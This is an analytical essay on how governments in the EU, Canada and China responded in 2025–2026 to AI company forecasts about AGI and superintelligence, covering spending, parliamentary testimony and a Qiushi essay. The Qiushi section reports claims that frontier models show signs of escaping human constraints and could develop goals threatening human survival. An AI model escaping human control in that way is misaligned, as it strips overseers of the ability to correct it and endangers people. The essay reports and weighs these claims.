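
Shrishak and Birhane point to an explicit claim about AGI in only one of the four, the AI Continent plan. The von der Leyen speech can't have caused the plan, because the Commission had published it the month before. The Commission had also already launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, which Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2025) lists under 18 February. The same belief could still have motivated both the speech and the spending. But the plan's aim, according to CNRS's *Artificial intelligence*, is to make the EU a global leader in AI, and a government could want that for the same reasons it wants a car industry.

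Europe also had a reason to spend that applied whether or not AI was on the way to AGI, which was to depend less on other countries' technology. On the day of von der Leyen's speech, Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called for more investment to secure Europe's "technological sovereignty", while warning that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight. The case for sovereignty grew stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its best models to comply with an American order and European customers lost them too. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, called this "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

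The chatbot needs the least justification. The Commission built GPT@EC, a general-purpose assistant for officials, to keep the information they type in under its control, according to the European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office*. It costs about €2.3 million a year. If an hour of an official's time was worth €50, it would pay for itself by saving 10,000 officials about five hours each a year. Shrishak and Birhane add that it relies on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. Most of that period predates the current excitement about AI, so it would be unfair to count the whole sum as a cost of hype. However, the pilot used OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, so it did little for Europe's independence.

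Shrishak and Birhane say the "AI first" policy "imposes" AI on people regardless of merit, but the wording they quote only asks organisations to consider using it. Officials could still feel pressure to adopt AI, and if it assessed benefit claims poorly, claimants would suffer. That harm would come from overestimating existing AI, which doesn't require believing in AGI.

The data-centre target is the hardest to judge. Tripling capacity in five to seven years means growth of about 17–25% a year. Existing AI and ordinary cloud services would justify some of that growth, but the more capacity planners want for training frontier models, the more the case for the target depends on those models being worth the money. The Commission could separate the two kinds of demand by publishing how much capacity it would want if AI stopped improving. The environmental objection applies even if the companies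 are right. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the country's environmental regulator has warned that Ireland is not on track to meet its 2030 emissions targets.

Shrishak and Birhane therefore have good evidence that company forecasts got into official documents, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts determined what the EU bought. Belief in the forecasts and the wish for digital sovereignty can be hard to separate, even within one speech. In a speech about strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that machines had surpassed human intelligence for the first time, and he endorsed Huang.

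### Borrowing from Amodei again

In 2025 von der Leyen described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. By September 2026 she was saying that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, which *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls a "major shift". The change is hard to explain as a loss of belief, because AI had become far more capable in the meantime. She may have concluded that Europe would not catch up.

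She also promised to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier". A Commission president had again repeated a chief executive's words, this time only four days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The accompanying policy was better, though. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) also promises cooperation with other countries on model evaluation, verification and early warning. This would give officials their own evidence about AI, which is close to what the scientists had asked for. If the evaluators found that progress had stalled, the Commission could stop worrying about its pace.

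Some European ministers were more suspicious. On the day of her speech, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that calls to slow down served the interests of American AI companies, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). He may be right about their interests, but France could still use the evaluations to check the companies' claims.

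### Canada hears the opposite argument

Three weeks after the scientists' letter, Connor Leahy drew a very different conclusion from the companies' publicity. Leahy runs Conjecture, an AI safety company, and advises ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. On 1 December 2025 he told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that the companies' research departments were advertising superintelligence as their "primary goal". "This is not a secret operation," he said, and it was "something the government can act on now". The House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025) records three recommendations:

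- Canada should publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction.
- It should start negotiating an international ban, which would also restrict and monitor steps towards superintelligence such as recursive self-improvement.
- It should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil.

The scientists and Leahy could both be right, because an advertisement can be good evidence of what a company is trying to do without being good evidence of when it will succeed. Leahy also relied on forecasts, telling the committee that leading scientists thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030. But his first two recommendations would still make sense if it arrived later, since treaties take years to negotiate.

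His model was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. It shows that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger. However, scientists had already measured the hole in the ozone layer by then, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Negotiators of a superintelligence ban would be trying to prohibit something before anyone had built it, with less agreement about the danger and no obvious substitute.

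One committee member, Mr. Hardy, raised the usual objection that if Canada stopped, other countries would take the lead. Leahy's colleague Gabriel Alfour answered that stopping would not hurt Canada, because no country, including the one that built it, could control a superintelligence. If he is right, no country would benefit from taking the lead, but the committee could not settle that in one morning. Alfour did not want countries to act alone against their own interests, and he thought they would need international agreements to restrict things with other valuable uses, such as data centres.

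Another member, Ms. Lapointe, asked how important public testing bodies such as Canada's AI safety institute were. Alfour thought acting was already more important than measuring, but he suggested it would be useful to measure how few people a company needed to develop its AI. An institute could track that without deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

The committee continued its study in January and February 2026, hearing from Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, as well as the Future of Life Institute and a Canadian AI safety group, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026). But by April its chair was complaining that competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship were keeping it from topics like AI, as reported in The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). Leahy had disturbed some members, as Lapointe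 told the witnesses, so disbelief was not the only obstacle. Two American senators likewise took AGI seriously and still couldn't pass a bill.

Other committees concentrated on AI that people were already using. The heritage committee called for clear labels on AI-generated content, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). The industry committee's hearings, which ended in June, covered subjects such as autonomous weapons and public trust (Giuliani, 2026). On 1 December 2026, exactly a year after Leahy testified, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026) described cross-party interest in a permanent committee on AI. The year it took Parliament to reach this stage is relevant to estimates of how long an AI inspectorate would take to set up.

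The government did more than Parliament, without accepting Leahy's premise. When asked in September 2026 whether AI posed an existential risk, Solomon did not answer directly, saying "We take all the risks seriously." He pointed to $50 million for the safety institute and announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that is trying to build safer AI. Trustworthy AI would be useful even if nobody built superintelligence, so Solomon could support the project without answering the question.

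That same week Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the international board that monitors risks to the financial system. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wanted policy to focus more on the technology "as it exists today" and in the near future. He accused a few Silicon Valley companies of seeking regulatory capture, and called estimates of the chance of extinction a "gut vibe check". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest too. His point about the estimates is fair, but Carney's board could start collecting reports of incidents without such an estimate.

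### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

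Those claims take up one sentence of a long essay, much of which is about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. The author gives no source for the signs of escape and does not mention any company's plans. The author recommends safety "red lines", early warning and keeping AI under human control, but also recommends giving industry room to experiment and does not ask anyone to slow down.

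jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collects several readings of the essay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Even the translation is open to dispute, because some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. On that reading the passage sounds less like a reference to recursive self-improvement, but the warning about human survival is just as plain.

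The order of events suggests that the essay followed official thinking more than it led it. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said in an interview with 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that in September China had published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which names loss of control as a risk. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, November 2026) reports that on 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. If "whole life cycle" includes what a lab does with a model before release, the standards could cover some of the same risks as California's rule on internal use. They could also be mostly about paperwork, and until the agency publishes them nobody can tell how much a fear of losing control influenced them.

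China's government has its own interests in this debate. The *Qiushi* article uses the shared danger to argue for international cooperation and against unilateral export controls, which have limited China's access to advanced chips. A critic could call the warning diplomatic marketing, but it could still be true.

According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they might automate their research without expecting the dangers that worry Amodei. China's regulators would then have to decide whether to take the labs' plans more seriously than the labs do.

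Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but China's brief record of the meeting adds little detail. Miailhe had suggested in October that the two countries begin by monitoring safety incidents, reporting them to each other and responding to them. They could do that without agreeing on whether an intelligence explosion is coming, and the attack on Hugging Face had already given them a reason to start.
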